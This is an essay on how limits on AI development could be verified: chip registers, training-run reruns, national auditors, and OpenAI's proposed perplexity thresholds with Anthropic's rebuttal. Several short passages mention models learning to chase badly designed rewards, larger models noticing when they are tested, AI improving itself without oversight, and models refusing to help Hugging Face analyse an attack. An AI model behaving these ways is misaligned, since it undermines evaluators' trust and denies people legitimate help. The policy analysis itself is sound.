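A broader agreement could cover conduct. Imran Khalid argues in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that the two governments should agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each will do when an autonomous system acts without orders. Neither side would have to reveal how good its models are. Khalid also wants shared rules on what AI vendors must detect, log and report. His example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a suspected Chinese state-linked group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Export rules would not have caught the campaign, which Anthropic detected itself.

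In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a similar promise, that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

### Why inspecting AI exposes secrets

Inspectors checking whether a state is keeping to a limit on AI need enough access to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this much access would also reveal algorithms, training data and how the armed forces use them. A rival could use this knowledge to copy the technology or find weaknesses in the weapons that depend on it. Even an honest state therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

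"Dual Use Deception" argues that a technology falls in a "dead zone" for arms control when its military and civilian versions look nearly identical and it runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear power occupies a small niche, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector with full access to a leading AI model might learn something about all of them.

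Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. States could require weapons to use separate hardware, isolated networks or technical markers that civilian systems lack. They point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the two were easy to tell apart because the missiles sat in hardened silos at remote sites while space rockets stayed above ground, though nobody had made this change for the sake of arms control. Under their proposal, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards for AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets.

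The missile example worked because armies had their own reason to build silos, which was to help missiles survive an attack. A state that wants to hide a weapon has no such reason to put a marker in its software and could easily leave it out. The standards would be more useful for reassuring a rival about systems a state is willing to show. They would do little about small groups, which use civilian models anyway.

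### Chips, data centres and training runs

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI development start with chips, since frontier training needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

**Counting chips.** Manufacturers would record who bought each chip, and inspectors would later ask owners to show them a random sample. If an owner has secretly moved 1% of its registered chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The check is inexpensive and effective for registered chips, but it misses chips smuggled before they were registered and chips made in a domestic factory outside the scheme. It also doesn't show how owners use the chips they still have. A register of Nvidia chips would become steadily less useful as China makes more of its own.

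Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could check how the chips are wired together, since training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of them. But the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, consists largely of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which from outside looks much like answering customers' requests. Inspectors would also miss work spread over many smaller sites, as well as better algorithms that get more from the same hardware.

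To make a training run checkable, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data and code used between them. An inspector would pick an interval at random, rerun the training and see whether it produced the next saved copy. This would show that the declared run took place as described, but it would not rule out another on undeclared chips. The inspector would also see the data and code that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect. Rerunning the training on a sealed machine that both sides trust might prevent this, if they could agree on who builds it.

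Inspectors who looked only for training runs above a set amount of computing could also miss most of a leading company's new models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than that, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

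All these checks concern how people build AI. Checking how armed forces use it is even harder, because a software update after an inspection can let a drone attack without a human order.

### Inspectors who answer to one government

Verification is much easier inside a country, where inspectors don't work for a foreign rival. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the federal law that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, internal use and release of a new model, and publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as its staff. Amodei argued that only law can make compliance widespread.

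His own company's voluntary measures show why. Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company also decides which work counts as capabilities and which as safety, which is exempt. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because the delay also appeared in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a competitor deciding whether to match the pause has little evidence on which to base that decision.

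National inspectors could also support an international rule. Under one proposal, an international body would certify each country's regulator instead of inspecting companies, and member countries would restrict trade in AI products from countries whose regulators failed. Aviation works in a similar way. The body's inspectors would see the regulator's methods but not necessarily the models. A government that wanted its companies to cheat could tell its regulator to ignore violations, so certification is better suited to enforcing rules against careless companies than limits on states.

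### A limit measured by perplexity

The most ambitious recent proposal would limit how capable AI may become. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He warned that AI could drive fundamental advances in its own training as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

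Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers usually quote its logarithm, also called the loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 when models began solving open problems, and Pachocki expects the further abilities at close to 2.

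The measure is attractive because it doesn't require predicting which dangerous skill will appear next. A test for bioweapons knowledge, by contrast, can't detect a different ability that nobody thought to test.

Comparing companies is difficult, though. OpenAI's figures come from its own unpublished code, which rivals cannot use. A public test text could end up in a model's training data, which would make the score meaningless, so a trusted party would have to keep a test text secret. Companies also cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models get a lower figure per token. If one model's loss totals 800 over a text of 1,000 tokens, it averages 0.80 per token. A rival that predicts the text equally well but cuts it into 1,250 tokens would average 0.64,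 below Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool. But as the basis for a limit it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. IT之家 gives the comparison he made with an Anthropic index of capability:

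| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Other evidence also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. He still finds the measure useful as one of several, and Pachocki did write of "perplexity and other measurements".

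Kaplan also expects companies to game the figure, and to put more effort into reinforcement learning if only the first stage of training is limited. That could make AI less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Larger models have recently shown less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, where Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, compared with 3.19 for the much smaller Haiku 5.5. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested. He would combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, resident auditors, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor.

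His package is harder to game than a single number, but it relies more on judgement, and a rival government would find it harder to check from outside. Both approaches need people inside the laboratories. Neither would remove dangerous abilities that models below the limit already have, and several existing models can already give meaningful help with known biological weapons. If only the leaders stop at a limit, followers can catch up. To reduce misuse by small groups, a capability limit therefore has to be combined with rules on release.

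### When some developers stay outside

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down by itself without necessarily losing its lead, which answers a familiar objection to all such rules, that they bind only those who comply. The article estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs are actually only about seven months behind because they learn from American models and methods. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about that much of their lead. If they instead delayed each release by six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, and the gap might barely change.

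This answer depends on how much followers rely on the leader. Khalid cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who thinks distillation matters less each year, because if copying outputs were enough, every lab would already be at the frontier. If he is right, an American delay would shrink the American lead more than ChinaTalk expects. If ChinaTalk is right, delaying American releases would also delay Chinese open-weight models, which would give defenders more time even without any Chinese company's agreement.

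For misuse, the least careful developer can set the level of safety for everyone. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led international body, argues that individual countries' rules struggle to contain AI because models and their effects cross borders. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous open model in a given year, and that a rule reduces this to zero for those who accept it:

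| Developers outside the rule | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

Persuading half the developers reduces the risk by only a quarter, and most of the benefit comes from the last few. The same coverage would nearly halve the risk of accidents inside laboratories. If each of the ten developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one is 9.6% a year, and a rule that prevents accidents at half of them lowers it to 4.9%. Partial rules are therefore better at preventing accidents than at preventing the spread of models. A rule on open releases would achieve little if it left out the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, but a rule requiring tests of only American models before their developers use them could still prevent American accidents.

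Rules can also slow defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help it analyse an attack. The effect depends on what the rule delays. A waiting period before a company uses a model to build its successor does not reduce access for hospitals or software maintainers, but a ban on general release does unless the rule gives them access first.

Partial rules are more useful when someone outside the agreement still needs something from those inside it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, which can stop a customer who uses an unregulated model. Chinese developers that want to sell in Europe must meet European rules, even though China has no part in writing them. Neither approach works when a developer gives its model away and the user needs only a computer, so partial rules protect better against biological attacks than against cyberattacks.
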